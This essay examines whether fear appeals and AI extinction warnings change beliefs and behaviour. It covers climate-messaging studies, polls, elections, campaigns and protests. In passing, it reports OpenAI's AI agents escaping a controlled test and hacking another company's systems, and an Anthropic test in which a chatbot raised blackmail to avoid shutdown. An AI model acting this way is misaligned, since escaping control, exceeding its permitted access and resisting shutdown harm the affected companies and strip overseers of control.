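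Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals change what people do. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that some opponents think they work only in very rare cases. An analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, cited by Bigsby and Albarracín, found an effect on behaviour of just 0.11 standard deviations across eight comparisons, which could be due to chance. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of those articles measured behaviour, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

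### Gloomy messages about climate change

Feinberg and Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire warnings can make people doubt the danger. Many people believe that the world is just, orderly and stable. The prospect of climate catastrophe threatens that belief, and some people protect it by denying or discounting climate change.

They tested this in two experiments. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, they measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world. The students then read a news article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. In the second, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people online unscrambled sentences meant either to strengthen their belief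 in a just world, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", or to weaken it, such as "Often, justice will not prevail". The participants then answered questions about their scepticism.

Both experiments supported the theory, but they had only 142 participants in total. In the first, the hopeful ending was less dire than the other and also offered solutions, so students who read it may have been responding to the solutions. That would fit Witte's theory just as well.

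In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) concluded that frightening images of climate change attract attention well but are generally poor at making people feel personally engaged.

The experiment in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) was far larger, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of 11 exercises or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then rated their beliefs about climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit.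 The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, and willingness also rose among people who doubted climate change. But people who saw the message completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who were initially sceptical or unsure.

Tree planting may have dropped for reasons other than despair. The exercises that reduced it also took the longest, so some participants may have had less time or patience left for the task, though adjusting for time removed only some of the negative effects. Another exercise, writing a letter for a child to read in the future, raised policy support more than any other but also reduced tree planting. Behavioural scientists asked to predict the American results couldn't accurately predict the effects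 on tree planting.

Arguments about whether doom messages "work" often combine four outcomes that need separate evidence:

| Outcome | Example of a measure | Evidence on alarming messages |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Agreement that climate change is a serious threat | Scepticism rose in two small experiments; belief didn't fall overall in the 63-country study |
| Worry | How afraid people say they feel | Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis measured it |
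| Sharing | Willingness to post a climate tip | Rose by 12.1% in the 63-country study |
| Costly action | Pages of the tree-planting task; getting vaccinated | Fewer pages completed; no effect on vaccinations in the only study measuring behaviour in the review of 54 articles |

In the 63-country study, the gloomy message increased sharing but reduced tree planting, even though in every group the people who were willing to share the tip also planted more trees. So a campaigner whose supporters show the same pattern can't assume that a message that gets more shares will also get more volunteers. The 150 million views of Jacob Coxon's post are good evidence that his warning spread, but not that it made people willing to do anything difficult.

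Different kinds of worry may also have different effects. *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, a 2026 study of about 400 people, measured ten emotions participants were feeling at the time. Those who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. Neither emotion predicted belief in climate change or effort on a tree-planting task. Dread may be closer than fear to what people feel about a danger they can't escape. But the study didn't induce either emotion, and with ten emotions to compare, one or two links could easily arise by chance.

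### People who think it is too late

Climate researchers call the belief that it is too late to act *doomism*. The commentary *I have no future* argues that doomism isn't supported by the science, creates despair and undermines action. It plausibly has those effects on people who believe it, but surveys suggest that few do. In YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, 9% of Americans said it was already too late to avoid the worst effects.

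The figure was similar in Canada, where the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reports a 2025 survey of 1,431 people. About 11% to 12% believed that climate action no longer matters, but respondents guessed that 42% of Canadians did. This misperception could discourage action, since joining a campaign seems less worthwhile to someone who thinks almost half the country has given up.

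Fatalism was more common among heavy social media users, reaching 37% among Bluesky users. What they read there may have made them fatalistic, or people who had already lost hope may have sought out others who felt the same way. About 18% of Canadians remembered a headline in which the environmentalist David Suzuki said "it's too late". This shows that such a statement can reach many people, but not that it changed their minds.

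Pessimism about what governments will do is much more common, and it often goes with wanting them to do more. The share of Democrats who think countries won't do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Yet 87% of Democrats in the 2026 poll supported more US climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The two shares add up to 156%, so at least 56% of Democrats must hold both views.

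The Pew results suggest that people often keep asking for action even when they think the world can prevent a catastrophe but won't. The results don't show whether those people would do more if they were less pessimistic.

People also fail to act for reasons other than hopelessness. Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, asked 1,580 Americans about arguments that accept climate change but excuse doing little about it, such as that action would hurt the economy, that technology will solve the problem later, or that somebody else is responsible. Large parts of the public hold such beliefs, according to DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026). A more frightening message wouldn't rebut any of these arguments.

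Avoidance is also easily mistaken for indifference. *From eco-consciousness to apathy* describes a questionnaire that measures apathy about climate change separately from withdrawal, which means avoiding a subject that feels overwhelming. People who scored higher on withdrawal tended to have much stronger negative feelings about climate change (a correlation of 0.76) and less apathy. Gowers's reluctance to read Yudkowsky and Soares's book was a somewhat similar kind of avoidance.

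### How far this applies to AI extinction

The harm from climate change grows with the amount of warming, so a campaigner can truthfully say that it is never too late to prevent some of it. Extinction either happens or doesn't, but someone warning about AI can still say that every reduction in its probability is worthwhile. This may be less motivating when the probability is very high. Cutting a risk from 99% to 98% saves as many lives in expectation as cutting it from 2% to 1%, but people may see the first as pointless and the second as halving the danger. None of the health or climate experiments tested this.

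The larger difference is in what one person can do alone. Somebody who gets a tetanus vaccine protects herself whatever anyone else does. Somebody worried about climate change can at least reduce her own emissions. But almost nobody can make herself safer from superintelligence by changing her habits. Her efforts help only if they influence a government or company, if enough others also act, and if the resulting policy works. A listener who doubts any of these will have low perceived efficacy even if she puts the risk at 10%, so replacing 99% with a lower number won't by itself give her a reason to act.

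Someone who hears an alarming message about AI needs something like *proxy efficacy*, which *Constructive Climate Communication* (Ryan, 2023) describes as the belief that institutions can carry out effective policies if the public presses them to. People with more proxy efficacy tend to be more involved in civic life, though involvement may also produce that belief. This suggests that messages about AI should name a specific policy and give evidence that public pressure has changed similar policies before.

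Fear appeals may also be weaker for problems that people can't solve alone. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, the average effect was 0.55 standard deviations for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment. The environmental figure comes from just 11 comparisons, and the two groups of messages differed in other ways too. Still, it is probably the better guide to the effect of a frightening message about AI, since people can't solve that problem alone either.

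Beliefs about AI may be easier to change than beliefs about climate change. Participants in the 63-country study already rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100 on average, so a message could not raise it much. Many people have only recently heard that AI could cause extinction, and experiments with AI warnings are a better guide to their reactions than any climate study.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for lasting habits, such as exercise. An alarming message about AI is therefore more likely to get someone to sign a petition than to keep them campaigning for the years a treaty might take.

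## How the public has responded to AI extinction warnings

Since 2023, researchers have run a few experiments on warnings about AI extinction. People who heard or read a warning usually gave extinction a higher probability afterwards, or said they were more worried about it. By autumn 2026, polls showed that most Americans were concerned and wanted AI companies to slow down, but hardly any voters said AI had decided their vote in the November elections.

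### Experiments with AI warnings

The largest study tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

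These results are about individuals. A parliament has limited time for new laws, so extinction risk could still take time away from other subjects, even if no voter became less worried about those subjects.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make existential risks better known, asked 500 American and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, showed them a news article or video about the danger, and asked again. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The study had no control group that read about something else, and participants could easily guess which way the researchers hoped their answers would move. The Observatory also didn't check how long the effect lasted.

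*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". They chose from seven ranges, the highest being "above 95%".

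About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across the two surveys. Of those 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That overstates how persuasive the event was, because the ranges are 20 points wide and any move to the next range shifts the reported median by 20 points.

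People who knew little about the subject moved the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

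All these groups had similar estimates before the talk. The experts had presumably taken the arguments into account already, so hearing them again gave them no reason to change their estimates. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard many new arguments may have rated their earlier knowledge lower. That would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts. There were also only ten experts, so the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people.

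This study had no control group either, and the audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey was anonymous, but both researchers were on stage and Soares had co-written the book under discussion, so anyone who liked them had a reason to give the answer they seemed to want. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise across all 129 respondents was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

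The audience also became more confident in their estimates, and the increase was largest among those who had known little. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. The same pattern would also appear if an hour with a confident speaker had made newcomers overconfident.

None of these studies varied the probability stated in the warning, so they can't show whether claiming near-certainty persuades more people than giving a modest figure.

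### Why extinction is a weak campaign theme

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children were also highly effective. Extinction ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

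Trippenbach and colleagues present this as evidence about which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. But they measured only which messages people picked, so the scores show how strongly people preferred some messages to others, not how many would act on them. If a message about jobs would get nine readers in a hundred to sign a petition and one about extinction would get eight, jobs could still score much higher, and the scores might look the same if the extinction message would get only one. Even the highest-scoring theme may not lead to political action, because people in the researchers' focus groups tended to see retraining or protecting their jobs as their own responsibility.

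Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. On the mental health theme, one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled the average down considerably.

The researchers have ties to advocacy. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want the public to demand stronger rules, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But Seismic's earlier surveys had already suggested that jobs and relationships were more promising themes, and independent researchers might have written the extinction messages differently.

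Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. Their test can't distinguish among these explanations, or rule out the simpler explanation that people found the other dangers more believable.

Some people have explained their doubts in their own words. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans whether they agreed with the 2023 statement that names AI extinction, together with pandemics and nuclear war, as a global priority. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their reasons into themes:

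- 36% said other problems were more important, and climate change came up especially often.
- 23.4% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction.
- 21.6% said that AI wasn't a threat yet.
- 8.8% said that AI would stay under human control, and another 8.8% mentioned its benefits.
- 2.9% called the idea science fiction.

Only about 7% of participants said outright that AI wouldn't cause extinction, though others may have thought so without writing it down. Many objected mainly to the comparison with nuclear war, and someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons could still want strict rules for it.

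Most people who answered "not yet" didn't explain why nobody needed to prepare. One said Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had gone by. AI has improved greatly since this survey, so the first objection is probably less common now. The second becomes more persuasive every year that humanity survives, at least to people who treat old warnings as false alarms.

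### What the polls asked

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction in different ways. The table shows four questions from 2026. The figures come from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026, reporting a poll for Politico), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society* (2026).

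| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | 29 May to 3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, 2,064 adults | 13 to 15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, adults | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
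| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, adults | Published 21 October | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% said "high risk" |

The differences between the polls' results could all have arisen without anyone changing their mind. Treated as one series, the polls would show fear of extinction more than doubling, from 27% in June to 63% in September, and then almost halving by late October. Including an October 2025 YouGov poll, in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, would add a steep fall before June.

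A voter who puts the probability of extinction at 10% wouldn't call extinction likely, but she could reasonably call the risk moderate, say she was very concerned, and describe a one in ten chance of everyone dying as a high risk. If every American answered as she did, the first poll would show 0% and the other three would show 100%. The gaps between these results therefore mostly reflect differences in what was asked.

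Even polls that use the same wording can get different results. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% of American voters agreed with the 2023 statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement among Americans in its first survey. Disagreement was 26% in that survey and 31% in a follow-up that used the same statement.

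Headlines also make the answers sound more alike than they are. The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* includes the 26% who saw only a moderate risk. The 17% who answered "almost certain" chose the strongest option on a list, and some of them may have meant that they were very worried, not that they put the probability above 95%. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of both Trump and Harris voters chose that option, while 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose the next one, calling the risk significant.

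Comparing answers within a single poll is safer, because the same people use the same scale. In the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, but 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, and even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Some of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of people using AI to cause harm.

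The options pollsters offer matter just as much when they ask what should be done. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are compatible, since many people who would choose a pause over continued development might prefer a slowdown to either.

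Polls find support for slowing AI development even when they word the question differently. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% say "too fast". Some people want slower development without expecting extinction. In Politico's poll, 48% of respondents wanted a pause but only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, so at least 11% wanted a pause without giving either of those answers.

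### What changed after September 2026

Measuring the effect of the September warnings requires a question asked in the same words before and after them, and two of these polls included one. Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society, and the share saying so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest so far. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had a similar margin, the margin for the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

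A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had issued their warnings between the two polls.

Neither question mentions extinction. Someone who already disliked AI because it threatened her job would have given the same answer in March and September, even if Coxon had persuaded her that AI could also kill everyone. None of these polls seems to have asked about extinction in the same words before and after the warnings, so belief that AI could cause extinction may have changed more than general opinion of AI did.

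Even a large rise would have been hard to attribute to the warnings. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. News about the attack was still coming out during the week of Politico's poll, and the heads of several AI companies had just called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about those calls. Most of the public had therefore heard about the warnings, the incidents and the companies' reactions within a few weeks.

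Each event may also have increased the other's effect on the public. A warning that AI could escape human control is more believable just after some AI agents have done so, and the hack probably seemed more frightening once researchers had said where it might lead. If someone needed both to change their mind, the change can't be divided into a share due to the warning and a share due to the hack.

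Some worries about AI had also been growing for other reasons. The Associated Press found that about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams. In a before-and-after comparison, part of a longer trend can easily look like the effect of one dramatic week. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's avoids this problem because all the groups are exposed to the same outside news and differ only in the headlines they are shown.

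### Trust in the people giving the warnings

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% did not trust them at all, 29% did not trust them much, and 3% trusted them a lot. Yet in a Politico poll, about half of Americans said that leaders who warn AI could ultimately kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune.

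These results are consistent if people can believe a warning is sincere without trusting the speaker to deal with the danger. CBS News found that people tend not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. When an executive says his product might kill everyone and then keeps building it, the public has reason both to believe he is worried and not to rely on him.

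Distrust may therefore increase support for regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Extinction warnings can't be credited with all of this support, since people could want such standards because of hacking or fraud. But only a minority seems to suspect that the warnings are marketing.

### Why worry has produced few votes

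An issue's *salience* is how high it ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on. In June, The Argument found that only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and included AI. So more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. About two thirds of the voters who prioritized AI apparently had some other reason for doing so.

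The headline on those results, that a quarter of voters "don't care", goes too far. A list of two issues leaves out anything a voter ranks third. Voters may also think that extinction is likely but distant, or that no candidate would do anything about it. Some people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely may never have considered it before hearing the question. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives.

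Poll results on how much an issue matters to voters also depend on how pollsters ask about it, because an issue can be a major factor for millions of people but the main one for very few of them. After the November elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

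Voters did act on AI when they had local measures to vote on. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed the buildings and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Research on efficacy would predict this result, since voters can support a local ban in one afternoon and see it take effect.

However, these votes weren't mainly about extinction. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed having data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Extinction warnings may have added to that distrust. Nathaniel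 Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argues that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks reinforced people's anxieties.

The low ranking matters because politicians have less reason to act on opinions that don't decide votes. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, powerful people and institutions mostly determine the policy. The AI industry is ready to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in 2025. Its affiliated groups backed candidates from both parties.

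But people can give AI low priority without opposing its regulation. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A government that regulated AI would probably please more people than it angered, even though few of them had voted for that reason.

Public priorities can also change quickly once a danger becomes real. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI as important to voters as abortion. The summer's hacking incidents are some evidence that the crisis would have to be larger than those, because AI agents had already broken into a company's systems months before Cygnal's poll produced its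 1% figure.

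## What people who accept the high figures do

Hardly any voters rank AI as their most important issue, but some people who expect it to end humanity have changed how they live. Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement, Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and a protester received a jail sentence from a San Francisco judge. There is much less evidence about how people with a high p(doom) generally behave.

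### Saving, work and children

People who expect extinction soon have a reason to spend now instead of saving for retirement. Economists looked for this effect during the Cold War. In a 1993 paper, Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod reported that Americans who had come to think nuclear war less likely also tended to save more. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of people who expect an AI catastrophe.

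People's careers are a poor guide to their figures, because two people can share a belief and act on it in opposite ways. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and works at Anthropic, hoping to make its systems safer. Jeffrey Ladish, who tells strangers in bars "I think we might all die", left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research. Their main disagreement may be about where a worried person is most useful, rather than how great the danger is.

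*Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) describes a survey that asked engineering students how important it was to consider p(doom) when using or developing AI. They generally thought it was important but were sharply divided over how large the risks are. A student can think the question is important without changing their choice of courses or job.

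The closest evidence on having children is about climate change. A 2021 survey in *The Lancet Planetary Health* asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries how they felt about climate change, and 39% said it made them hesitant to have children. Saying this is much easier than deciding not to have any, and many respondents were years away from the decision.

### The Paradox of Doom

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that expecting extinction can make people less willing to pay to prevent it, because the belief makes them impatient.

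In their model, humanity goes extinct with probability M in each period, such as a year. If it survives, each person dies with probability m. These risks stay the same over time and at every age, and they are people's only reason to prefer the present to the future. A selfish person doesn't care which risk kills her, so she values a benefit t years away at (1 − M)ᵗ × (1 − m)ᵗ of its value today, which is the chance that she will be alive to enjoy it.

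People who care about their descendants still value a benefit that arrives after their own death, because their children can enjoy it. When births exactly replace deaths, the individual risk of death m drops out, and a benefit at time t is worth (1 − M)ᵗ times as much as the same benefit today, where M is the extinction risk. No descendants would be left to enjoy the benefit after extinction, so extinction risk makes even the most altruistic person more impatient.

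The table applies this formula to four beliefs about the next ten years, assuming that the yearly risk then continues unchanged.

| Perceived risk of extinction within ten years | Yearly risk M | Value today of a benefit ten years away | Value today of a benefit thirty years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 90% | 73% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 36.9% | 1% | 0.0001% |

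Growiec and Prettner conclude that as people come to believe the risk is higher, they become less willing to invest in anything whose benefits come later, including preventing extinction, which would raise the risk further. The one exception they allow is when people believe that a particular measure, such as pausing dangerous AI development, would lower the risk. People can then approve the measure and become more patient at the same time. This is close to the finding that alarming messages work better when they come with a remedy.

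The result depends heavily on the risk lasting forever. If population and consumption stay constant, the expected length of humanity's future in this model is 1 ÷ M years. Cutting the yearly risk from 10% to 9% lengthens it by about one year, while cutting it from 2% to 1% lengthens it by fifty. Prevention is worth less when the danger is high because the same risk will probably kill everyone in a later year anyway.

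But suppose the danger comes only once, when somebody builds superintelligence, and survivors can expect a thousand safe years. Cutting the risk from 99% to 98% then adds ten expected years, as does cutting it from 2% to 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares describe something closer to a single danger like this, so the paradox is weaker for the people most worried about AI than for someone who expects a new threat every year.

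Growiec and Prettner also find that the prospect of extinction makes people more impatient beforehand only if they don't know when it will happen. Someone who is certain that the world will end in 2036 has no extra reason to prefer spending in 2027 to spending in 2035, though they won't save for the years after 2036. The model takes the birth rate as given, so it can't be used to predict whether frightened people will have fewer children.

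### Expecting the end of the world

Growiec and Prettner's argument is purely theoretical, and the nearest survey evidence suggests the opposite. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Matthew Billet and colleagues asked 1,409 American adults about the end of the world. Nearly one in three expected it within their lifetime. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI.

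People who thought the end of the world was near judged the risk they read about to be more severe and were more willing to support extreme government action against it, such as spending a huge share of the national budget or imposing martial law. People who viewed the end of the world positively were also more willing to support such action, which puzzled the researchers. People who thought a divine force would cause the end were less willing.

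The model is about giving something up, however, and supporting a policy in a survey doesn't require that. The participants may also have had different events in mind. Billet told DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a comet destroying the Earth.

There is little data on distress. In the *Lancet Planetary Health* survey, 45% of young people said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily life. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* reports that people with lower neuroticism and less loneliness tended to have more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Expecting a catastrophe might make people anxious and cut them off from friends who don't share the fear. Anxious and lonely people might also find catastrophe easier to believe in. We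 can't distinguish between these explanations with a single survey, and people can be pessimistic about AI's impact without having a high p(doom).

### Letters, lobbying and videos

Campaigners who want many signatures usually leave out the probability. The 2023 statement on extinction risk included no number, so people with very different figures could sign. Below its list of p(doom) values, PauseAI similarly tells readers that they probably don't want companies to gamble with the future, however high their own figure is.

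Getting people to sign a letter is much easier than getting a policy adopted. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. In July 2026, staff at AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. About two months later, the heads of several companies called for a slower pace. The letter may have helped, but news of the attack by OpenAI's agents came out the same summer and gave executives a separate reason to do so.

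ControlAI, a British non-profit, lobbies politicians directly, and by December 2025 more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In September 2026, campaigners protested outside Downing Street to demand tougher controls. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest to Hubinger's figure.

ControlAI also pays people with large online audiences to make videos. All the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had about 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they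 made was about AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as extinction.

These campaigns have clearly drawn attention, but it is harder to know whether they changed anyone's mind, and the creators may not be convinced either. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill us.

People who make the videos also have an incentive to exaggerate. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a video by Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmailing someone to avoid being switched off. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

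### Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is on his group's list with a note that the "remaining 60%" of his estimate is largely "we can pause". That implies a p(doom) of about 40%, and a much higher figure if nobody pauses. His estimate therefore gives him more reason to campaign than the same 40% would give someone who thought a pause would make no difference.

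The marches for a pause on advanced AI are small and haven't obtained one. In February 2026 more than 300 people walked between the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and hundreds marched again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. One man there told a reporter he knew the danger sounded "very crazy", but that experts were warning of superintelligence within a year or two.

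Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by the time the group Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco on 17 September. Dozens of people came, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). They asked for an international treaty, urged staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to resign, and called on the city to declare an AI state of emergency. The contrast suggests that few people who see a warning go on to protest, although one person can view a post more than once and most viewers live far from San Francisco.

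The most widespread protest wasn't mainly about extinction. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a group founded that summer by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions, organised a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* reported about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's office, with signs about water and the power of technology companies.

Members of Stop AI, who want a permanent international ban, go further and break the law nonviolently. Sources differ on how strongly the group states the risk of extinction. Its notice for a 2025 trial says OpenAI is building something that "could kill everyone". KALW (2025) says the group claims that further development "will cause" extinction, while Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* says the group's members think extinction is likely. None of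 the three gives a percentage.

In February 2025, Stop AI members chained the front door of OpenAI's offices shut and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away, but they refused. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness at the trial of one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn. The jury convicted her of four offences (San Francisco District Attorney, *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*), and she said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". The judge later dismissed one count on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail.

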